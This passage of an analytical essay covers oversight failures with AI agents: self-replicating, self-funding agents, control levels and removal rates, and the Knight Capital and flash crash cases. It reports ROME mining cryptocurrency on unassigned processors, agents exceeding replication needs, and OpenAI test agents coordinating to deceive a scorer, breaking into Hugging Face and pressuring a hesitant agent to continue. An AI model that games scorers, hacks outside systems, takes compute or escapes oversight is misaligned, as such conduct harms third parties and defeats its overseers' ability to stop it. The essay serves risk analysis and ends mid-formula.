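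| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its strategy, tools and code | Remove copies faster than new ones appear, while the agent adapts to each countermeasure |

At Level 2, the sponsor can no longer stop the agent by refusing to pay, although the company that hosts it can still refuse service. At Level 3, stopping any one machine no longer stops the agent. People therefore lose the power to withhold money before the power to interrupt the agent. The order was reversed in the online shop, where refusing money and access was the last safeguard.

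Real systems need not reach the levels in this order. Qu and colleagues compare self-sovereign agents to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but those spread without earning money first, because the owners of the infected computers paid for the electricity. An agent that runs on hijacked computers likewise has few costs. A sponsor who finds the experiment interesting can also fund an agent at a loss for years. The earning condition therefore applies only to an agent that must cover its own costs.

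Breaking even on average is also not enough for survival. Suppose an agent gains or loses $1 each day. If both are equally likely, it meets the earning condition exactly but is certain to go broke eventually, however much it has saved. If it gains $1 on 55 percent of days, its chance of ever going broke is (0.45/0.55)^k with k dollars in reserve, which is 37 percent for $5 and 2 percent for $20. Qu and colleagues say that the agent would keep reserves against bad luck, but their inequality does not include them.

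### Five dollars a day

An invented example shows how the earning and replication conditions fit together. Each copy of an agent makes a surplus of $5 a day after paying its costs, a new copy costs $100, and all copies share one wallet. Twenty copies together then earn enough for one new copy a day, so the population grows by 5 percent a day if nobody interferes. If people remove a share d of the copies each day, the number N changes according to

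N(tomorrow) = N(today) × (1 + 0.05 − d).

The number of copies grows only if people remove fewer than 5 percent of them a day. A small change in the removal rate near that threshold makes a large difference to the number of copies after three months.

| Share removed each day | Copies after 90 days, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 8,070 |
| 3% | 594 |
| 5% | 100 |
| 7% | 16 |

The highest removal rate at which the population can still grow depends on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues also consider a design in which each copy has its own wallet. A copy must then survive for 20 days before it can afford its first offspring, and if someone removes it sooner, its savings are lost too. The population grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average, which requires a better than even chance of surviving those 20 days. This lowers the threshold from 5 percent a day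 to about 3.4 percent. Separate wallets protect the copies against the freezing of a single account, but they make growth slower and more fragile.

The outcome also depends on whether removal keeps pace with the population. An automatic detector might catch the same share of copies however many there are, while a team of investigators might remove at most ten a day. If the population grows by 5% a day, that team can eliminate 100 copies, which add 5 a day, but not 400, which add 20. The threshold is 200 copies, which add ten a day. A team that could end the problem in the first week may therefore be too small two months later.

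A cap set from outside slows growth and stops it from compounding. Suppose the payment provider limits the wallet to $200 a day for new copies, which is enough for two. Even with no removals, 100 copies then become 280 after 90 days, instead of about 8,070. If people also remove 1 percent of the copies each day, the number levels off at 200, where removals equal additions. At 3 percent, it levels off at about 67.

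A cap on the number of copies has a different weakness, because the agent can still accumulate money under it. If the hosting company allows at most 150 copies, the population reaches that limit on the ninth day, but the copies still earn a total of $750 a day. By day 90 they have saved about $60,000, enough for some 600 new copies as soon as anyone lifts the cap or the agent finds a second host. Similarly, the agent can get around a spending limit on one account if it can open another. Either limit works only if it covers everything the agent owns and the agent cannot change it.

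The example favors the agent by assuming that every copy keeps making a $5 daily profit, even though copies of the same agent look for the same jobs. If customers spend a total of $2,000 a day on these jobs and each copy costs $10 a day to run, running 200 copies uses up all the revenue, and growth stops without any action by an overseer.

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread across providers and countries. Their own inequality counts against this as a general claim, because a population that keeps losing more copies than it gains dies out. But they are right that the average removal rate can mislead. If one provider removes 10 percent of copies a day and another removes 2 percent, a lineage that dies out at the first can still grow at the second. Survival therefore depends mostly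 on how strict the laxest provider is and how much computing it can supply.

### What agents can earn

Tests of these conditions can show that an agent is able to do something when researchers ask for it, and incidents can show that an agent did something unasked. Only months of operation, with real bills and opposition, can show that a loop sustains itself.

The best test of ability to do paid work is the Remote Labor Index. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, it consists of 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers on the platform Upwork, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and was worth $632.60, while the median project was worth $200. For each project, three human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree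 94.4 percent of the time. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, calculated on 230 projects that the developers keep private.

When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models that led the ranking in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, its Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The previous leader had scored 4.17 percent. The best score had risen sixfold less than a year after the launch.

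These figures allow a rough check of the earning condition. If the projects an agent completes are worth as much as the average project, $632.60, its expected revenue per attempt is that amount times the automation rate. The testers also capped what each model could spend per project.

| Model | Automation rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending ceiling per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
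| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

By this estimate, all three models come close to covering their computing costs, despite a failure rate of 84 percent or more. But the estimate could be far off in either direction. The center set the cost ceiling high enough that few projects would reach it, so most attempts cost less. On the other hand, a few expensive projects pull up the average price. For a typical $200 project, Fable 5's expected revenue is about $32. The test also supplies the commissions, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, answer their questions and keep their trust after a bad job, and an agent that failed five out of six clients would soon have trouble finding more.

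Qu and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. The index gives this argument some support. Scale Labs found that early successes clustered in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so an agent that accepted only such jobs might do much better than average. But anyone else with access to the same models could offer the same services, and the price would probably fall.

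Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they caution that a high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession from end to end, because the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A trial at the research organisation Epoch AI supports this caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

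### A shop with a manager made of software

Separate projects can't test whether an agent can earn money month after month, as a business must. The most informative trial so far is Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco that the startup Andon Labs opened in April 2026. The startup put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes the terms: a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 in an account, a debit card and an instruction to turn the money into a profitable business. Luna chose the goods, set the prices, hired the staff and planned their shifts. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it forecast early on that the shop would make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

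etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, the shop run by the AI agent Luna had taken in around $20,000. The AI itself had cost about the same, leaving nothing for rent, wages or stock. Luna was asking $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25.

Published accounts disagree about the size of the loss. etailment reports that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget remains, while Entrepreneur reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. The smaller loss is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, or $37,500 after subtracting revenue. That accounts for nearly all of the smaller loss and leaves almost nothing for three employees' wages and the stock. Either Andon Labs paid some of the bills from other funds or one of the figures is wrong. By either account, the shop is far from funding itself.

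It also depended heavily on Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The lab helped with permits and, according to etailment, stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. One employee told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. In Qu and colleagues' terms, Luna is a Level 1 agent with unusually generous support from its sponsor.

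An agent that sells only digital goods would have lower costs than one running a shop, which has to pay rent. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. The agent's builder reported that figure on LinkedIn, without subtracting costs. Andon Labs has also found that more ruthless models made more money in its tests, so Luna may have lost money partly because it was considerate. It approved every request for time off, even when the shop had to close for lack of staff. A less carefully trained model might come closer to breaking even, so economic failure may not keep such agents in check.

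### Computing power that nobody assigned

An agent that cannot earn enough to pay for computing power could still take it. The clearest published case is in *Let It Flow*, a technical report that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released at the end of 2025. It describes how they trained ROME, a model for long tasks with software tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions and so makes them more frequent.

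During training, the company's firewall reported a series of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. After comparing the alarm times with the training records, they concluded that the agent was responsible. It had diverted some of its training processors to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations to earn digital currency. This was not part of any task it had been given. The researchers explain it as a side effect of letting a model use tools freely while rewarding it for results during training.

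ROME's behaviour was unprompted, unlike that of an agent in a test where researchers tell it to make money. ROME also avoided the problem that Luna could not solve, because it used processors that Alibaba paid for. But the report does not describe the agent spending any proceeds on more computing or anything else, so the case shows one part of an economic loop, not a self-sustaining loop. An outside control also detected the behaviour. The account is the company's own, so its explanation of why the agent did this deserves less confidence than the fact that the processors did work nobody had assigned.

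### Making copies

Qu and colleagues describe how replication could work but report no test of it. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a test called RepliBench. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting the copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running there. It tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks. The best of five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible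 threat of replicating themselves.

The measure is more lenient than it looks. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which passes one half once p reaches 6.7 percent. A success rate that low may be enough for an agent that can retry for free and unnoticed, but not for one whose failures cost money and set off alarms. Success at separate tasks is also weak evidence of success at the whole chain. If four independent steps each succeed half the time, all four succeed only about 6 percent of the time.

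According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the success rate on its replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. These were controlled tests in which researchers told the agents to replicate.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 paper from a group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, examined what agents do when replication is only a means to another end. The researchers placed 21 models in realistic server environments where, for example, an agent had to keep a service running as its load rose and fell. Adding copies was a sensible response to overload, so the researchers did not count copying itself as a failure. They measured how often and by how much agents made more copies than needed. More than half of the models exceeded the researchers' risk threshold under this kind of operational pressure.

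This result is closer to the shop's agent than to a program that has escaped its operator. An agent that keeps too many copies running because the servers are busy wastes its operator's money, but the operator can delete the extra copies. The researchers also chose the threshold themselves. Still, the test shows that an agent can multiply beyond what its task needs without having the goal of surviving, by responding too strongly to a shortage. In a closed loop, one excessive response can trigger the next if the extra copies add load.

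The researchers recorded whether agents could make copies, or how many they made, but neither test measured λ_takedown, the rate at which cloud companies would find and remove unwelcome copies. The results therefore don't show whether λ_spawn exceeds λ_takedown anywhere.

The copies that Qu and colleagues describe also share a dependency that the inequality leaves out. A new copy receives the agent's code, memory and keys, but it may still buy access to a language model from the same supplier as the others. If that supplier refused them service, all the copies could stop on the same day. An agent built on a model whose weights anyone can download would avoid this, but each copy would need a more powerful and more expensive machine. In the example with the $100 copies, raising the price to $200 would halve the growth rate to 2.5 percent a day.

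### Getting better without help

Adaptation needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. The Center for AI Safety met a small version of this problem in its tests, where agents were too optimistic about their own work. It improved the results by adding a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the client's brief and sends them back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The two agents form a closed loop, but the testers limit it from outside by setting a budget that neither agent can raise.

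The center then tried to replace its human reviewers with an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. The judge rated newer models much too highly.

| Model | Passed by human reviewers | Passed by automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and the center says current agents are weakest at this kind of computer use. An agent that relied on a judge with this weakness would rate its performance at nearly three times its true level, and might expand a business that was losing money.

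The same experiment gives some reason to think adaptation could work anyway. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. An agent choosing between an old version of itself and a new one needs only the ranking. But the models differed widely, and a judge that can tell a strong model from a weak one may not detect whether a small change in strategy has helped.

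Customers judge a business better than any program can, and Luna had months of evidence from them in its shrinking bank balance. It does not seem to have learned much from that evidence. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had the information it needed to adapt, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider the employee. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, sees Luna's inaction as an example of a persistent weakness of AI agents, which often fail to act without a direct prompt.

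Qu and colleagues acknowledge that attempts at self-improvement can damage an agent's existing abilities, and that small early errors build up over long tasks. They do not expect larger models alone to solve these problems.

The adaptation loop changes an agent's methods and tools. In a more powerful kind of self-improvement, AI systems would do the research that produces their successors. Here too, growth depends on how much each round of improvement returns. Suppose every new generation speeds up research by 20 percent, but the next improvement takes 30 percent more work than the last. Each generation then takes about 8 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows down even though the systems keep getting better. If the next improvement takes only 10 percent more work, each generation takes about 8 percent less time than the one before. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely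 many generations would fit into twelve times the length of the first. Physical limits on experiments and chip production rule this out, but the pattern can hold for a while, possibly long enough to matter.

The work that people still do also limits this loop. If AI systems did half of the research instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the research would go only twice as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which include deciding what to build and whether to release it. A laboratory under pressure to move faster has the strongest reason to give up human review when little else is left to automate.

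## How speed and tight coupling defeat intervention

People who keep the right to stop a system still need time to do so. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, explains how operators of hazardous technology run out of time. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it classifies systems by two properties, coupling and complexity.

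In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another without delay and in a fixed order. There is little slack, and a pause or a spare part is available only if the designers planned for it. The lack of delay matters most for decision loops, so "tight coupling" here means that one part's action affects the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

A system is complex when its parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or grasp at once. This often happens because one component serves several others, linking parts that look separate on a diagram. A dam is tightly coupled because water moves fast once the wall gives way, but it is fairly simple because everyone knows where the water will go. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait until next week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow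 argued that such systems will sooner or later have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents normal because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs drilled responses under central command, because nobody has time to deliberate. An organisation cannot easily provide both when its system is complex and tightly coupled.

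### Steps before anyone intervenes

Let T be the time people need to intervene, counted from the first wrong step until the stop takes effect, and let t be the time the loop takes for each step. The number of steps before the intervention is then

n = T / t.

If each step puts an amount x at risk, the total exposure E is n times x, unless an outside cap C stops the loop sooner:

E = min(C, x × T / t).

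Suppose the online shop's agent wrongly orders a $5 server once a minute, and an engineer needs half an hour to notice, find the cause and stop it. By then the agent has placed 30 orders and spent $150. If it orders ten times a second, it spends $90,000 in the same half hour. A $200 spending limit that the agent cannot change caps the loss at $200, however fast the agent orders.

Of Perrow's two properties, tight coupling makes t small, and complexity makes T large because people have to work out what is going wrong before they can safely stop it. Training and better alarms can shorten T, but a person will always need at least a few seconds, and software can take thousands of steps in that time.

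The formula assumes that every step does the same damage and takes the same time. A loop that grows does more damage than the formula predicts, because its later steps are larger. If a single step would be intolerable, such as deleting the only copy of the company's records, only a check before that step helps.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Customer orders then activated old code on that server that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

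The old code split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and did not retest the old code. As a result, the server kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router, the program sending the smaller orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

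Knight averaged about 1,500 trades and $170,000 in losses per second. If the losses built up evenly, Knight would still have lost about $51 million had it stopped the router after five minutes.

Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting at about 8:01. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, which they had to know by heart. The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market, where it traded so fast that each minute was expensive. Because the system was complex, one attempted repair made the problem worse. It removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers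 began to run the old code as well.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, already required a cap. Brokers had to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The SEC's order does not use the word "independent" for these limits, but they have to be independent in the practical sense that they must work when the router is faulty and nobody is watching.

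Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than one second. Knight had the technology to enforce such a limit, since some strategies of one trading group shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits.

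In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certification required by the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The five-second pause

An automatic pause had worked two years earlier, in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They traced the fall to a fund manager's algorithm for selling about $4 billion of E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm aimed to supply 9 percent of the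 previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and caused the algorithm to sell faster.

The programs had different owners and weren't meant to form a cluster, but each one's output was the next one's input. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original seller sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Excluding short-term traders, sellers sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while buyers bought only about 50,000.

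At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. The pause was meant to break a chain in which falling prices trigger automatic sales that push prices down further. The official report, quoted by Drum (2010), found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound from this pause.

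The pause's effect is not certain, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it, but the recovery's timing, which matched the pause to the second, is strong evidence that the pause helped. According to FOW, the original seller's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, so the recovery did not begin because the seller stopped. The exchange's software interrupted the fall without identifying the seller or understanding the cause, so the market's complexity did not lengthen T. A false alarm would have stopped trading for only five seconds, which made it easier to let the software act without human approval.

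The pause covered only one contract, and the market for individual shares also ran short of buyers at about the same time. In June 2010, the SEC approved a broader rule that, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), requires exchanges across the country to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes. The halt applies everywhere because traders could otherwise continue on another exchange. AI agents working over the internet have no single exchange through which all their actions must pass.

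### How isolated agents became a cluster

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later let two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of separate agents.

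All of them could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first such message to a training run in May, when an agent asked whether others had a missing file. The shared service linked agents that were otherwise isolated, which is the kind of hidden connection that Perrow associated with complexity.

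The agents also had a common problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the improvised message board were among these. Many agents knew how to produce the expected answer by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, so a way to deceive the scorer would help all of them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

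Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some agents with little of their budget left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. These experiments are the best evidence that the agents had become a coupled cluster, because an agent working only for its own score would have had no reason to run them.

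About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board at its height, over 90 percent joined quickly. They gained control of some Hugging Face servers, took credentials and copied a limited amount of private data. Some agents refused to take part after reading the board. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent paused after noting that it should not harm an outside company's systems. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

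These figures are estimates. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site for about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. To read them, they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. The number of agents that posted messages is easier to establish than why agents joined, which takes more interpretation.

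### Eight days to an alert

OpenAI lists several occasions on which its staff or its monitoring tools noticed part of what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use the message board and saw unauthorised internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led to the test agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not be stopped |
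| 5 July | An alert after an outage revealed that agents had taken control of the shared service | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and closed known routes; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity by test agents | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came six days after the intrusion ended.

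These agents were slow compared with Knight's router, which made about 1,500 trades a second. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of two or three a minute. People could have stepped in between many of these actions if they had been watching. OpenAI failed to intervene mainly because T was long, and the same delay would have been more harmful with faster agents.

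The attack ended only partly because of Hugging Face's response. Wijk and colleagues find that activity fell sharply from the morning of 12 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. The limits on each run thus capped the agents' activity from outside, although they did not prevent the break-in.

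OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because the company tuned its monitoring on this incident. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At their average July pace, the agents would take about 75 actions in that time.

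A later incident suggests that alerts alone are not enough. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK, his complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape from its test environment within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, OpenAI had reduced the time it took to detect an escape much more than the time it took to stop one.

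### The powers that OpenAI kept

OpenAI never lost the power to interrupt its agents, but it lost track of them and did not use that power for days. By 23 July, it had shut down the known workloads of the model family that drove the attack and locked up the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI took ten days after the alert to find every copy, even though it had full control of the machines.

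The company could rebuild servers and remove the accounts the agents had created, but nobody could be sure that the private data copied to a public page had gone unread.

OpenAI could still withhold resources, because the models ran on its own computers. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that someone could have found the machines holding the weights and unplugged them. It also states that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computing power to run on. The agents did acquire computing power that nobody had given them. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and in a customer's account at a cloud company, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. But they used this computing power to carry out actions, while the models choosing those actions stayed on OpenAI's machines.

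The incident was therefore a loss of oversight, but the agents were far from self-sovereign. A self-sovereign agent pays for its own operation, but these agents earned nothing, and OpenAI paid to run them until it switched them off. Hyperdimensional nevertheless considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. The attack supports part of that forecast by showing that agents can obtain credentials and coordinate in large numbers without being told to. It provides no evidence that they can cover their costs or survive a determined attempt to remove them.

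### Can people run tightly coupled systems safely?

Perrow's pessimism has critics. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found organisations that ran dangerous operations at high speed with very few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Leaders there put safety ahead of output, staff train constantly, and people check one another's work and take small errors seriously. Orders normally come from the top, but in an emergency the person who knows most takes over, and even a junior sailor can halt operations on a carrier's deck. If the Berkeley researchers are right, one organisation can switch between the two kinds of management that Perrow thought incompatible.

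In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of American nuclear weapons. He sided mostly with Perrow because he found so many near-accidents in an organisation that had every reason to be careful. Even if the Berkeley account is right about aircraft carriers, it would apply to AI developers only if they met the same conditions.

Developers could meet the condition about authority fairly easily by giving every on-call engineer the right to stop a test and promising not to punish false alarms. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the alert to the right test but still advised against stopping it. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

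Learning from small failures has proved harder. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on leftover test data. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and the SEC later criticised this response as too narrow. In early July 2026, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing, and its agents found another within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A better-run organisation might have caught the problem in May or June, so Perrow's theory is no excuse for the delay.

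Mutual checking works less well among AI agents than among sailors. Two sailors have different training and habits, so one may notice what the other has missed. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and most accepted the same bad reasons after reading the same messages. Another copy is therefore a much weaker check than an independent person.

High-reliability organisations also know their equipment very well, often from decades of use. An organisation that has completed 3,000 operations without an accident can be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below about one in 1,000, but only if the operations are independent and conditions stay the same. An AI developer that introduces a new model every few months must restart much of this count each time. If the agents it tests influence one another, 3,000 tests may also amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent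 trials.

The final difficulty is having too little time to intervene. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and can hold departures on the ground when the sky is crowded, which gives them minutes to correct a mistake. This looser coupling accounts for part of their safety record. AI developers could do the same by running agents more slowly or limiting how many run at once, but they would lose some of the speed that makes agents useful. OpenAI plans instead to let software shut systems down in severe cases without waiting for a person. As with the exchange's five-second pause, people would set the conditions in advance and decide afterwards whether the system may restart.

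## How authority passes from institutions to an AI system

In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment, but it lost days because nobody did. An institution can also lose control of decisions without any incident, by handing them one after another to a machine because it is quicker. Shu and Wei modelled this process formally in May 2026. In their model, AI makes decisions easier to carry out, so organisations carry out more of them and send the work to whichever decision-maker is most efficient. It becomes harder to say which person is responsible for a result, and eventually an AI system controls more than any person or committee does, whether or not it seeks power.

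The model has five propositions and a theorem. Some of the proofs are circular, so each premise needs checking separately.

### Cheap decisions, and more of them

Shu and Wei begin with deployment friction, F, which is the cost of reliably carrying out a decision divided by the cost of making it. For a nuclear plant the ratio is enormous, because a design costs little next to the construction. An agent that already has permission to run commands can act on a decision for almost nothing. The number of decisions a system makes in each period, λ, grows according to

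λ(next period) = λ(this period) + α × C / F,

where C is the compute or other capability available to the system and α is how efficiently it uses this.

Suppose the online shop's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and α × C equals 100. That daily number rises by 10 each month if friction is 10, and by 100 if friction is 1. Shu and Wei assume that friction falls towards some floor above zero. Once friction reaches that floor, the monthly increase stays the same unless compute grows, and the model includes no reason for compute to grow.

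The definition of friction is also a problem. If AI cuts the cost of reaching a decision by 90% and the cost of carrying it out by 50%, F rises fivefold and the formula predicts slower growth, even though both costs have fallen. The premise holds only where the cost of acting falls faster than the cost of deciding, which is plausible for software with standing permissions but much less so for anything that involves building or shipping.

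A count of decisions says little about power, so Shu and Wei combine it with two other quantities. Decision-energy density is

E = λ × ι × ρ,

where ι is the average impact of a decision and ρ is its reach, the number of places or processes in which it takes effect. An agent that makes 100 pricing decisions a day, each of which moves $20 of revenue in each of 50 shops, has a density of $100,000 a day. The word "energy" is a metaphor, and Shu and Wei compare the concept to market power, which economists use without supposing that it is a physical substance.

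The paper's first proposition is that the density rises as friction falls. The proof assumes that changes in impact and reach are small, but they can outweigh the growth in the number of decisions. If the pricing agent switches to hourly adjustments, it might make 2,400 decisions a day, each worth 50 cents per shop. It would then be making 24 times as many decisions, but the density would have fallen to $60,000.

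### Why the work might concentrate

The next step is that work flows to the most efficient decision-maker. Shu and Wei give each candidate a utility,

U = q/c + η × m,

where q is the quality of its work, c its cost and m how well the rest of the organisation fits around it, with η setting how much that fit counts. The fit improves with use. Staff redesign their dashboards around the system's output, managers cut the posts it has replaced, and the procedures for unusual cases fall out of practice. Taking the work back then costs more than it would have at the start, even if everyone regarded the original decision as a trial.

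This feedback does not concentrate the work in one place under every rule that gives more work to the candidate with higher utility, so the proposition is too strong. Suppose an AI system has a utility of 60 and a human department 40, and the organisation divides the work in the same proportion. If use then adds 10 points in total, split in proportion to the work each does, the utilities become 66 and 44, and the shares stay at 60 and 40 percent however many times this repeats.

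Concentration does follow under the other rule that Shu and Wei mention, the softmax, in which shares depend exponentially on utility. If the AI system leads by a tenth of a point and each round adds one point, again split by share, its share of the work rises from 52 percent to 91 percent in eight rounds. Many organisations probably behave more like this. A firm that finds a cheaper payroll system usually moves the whole payroll to it rather than dividing the work between two systems in proportion to their merits. But this is an assumption about how managers behave, which the algebra doesn't prove.

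### Blurred responsibility and accumulated risk

Shu and Wei then argue that more AI decisions make it harder to trace a consequential action back to a person. They write the traceability T as

T ≤ β / (1 + γ × E),

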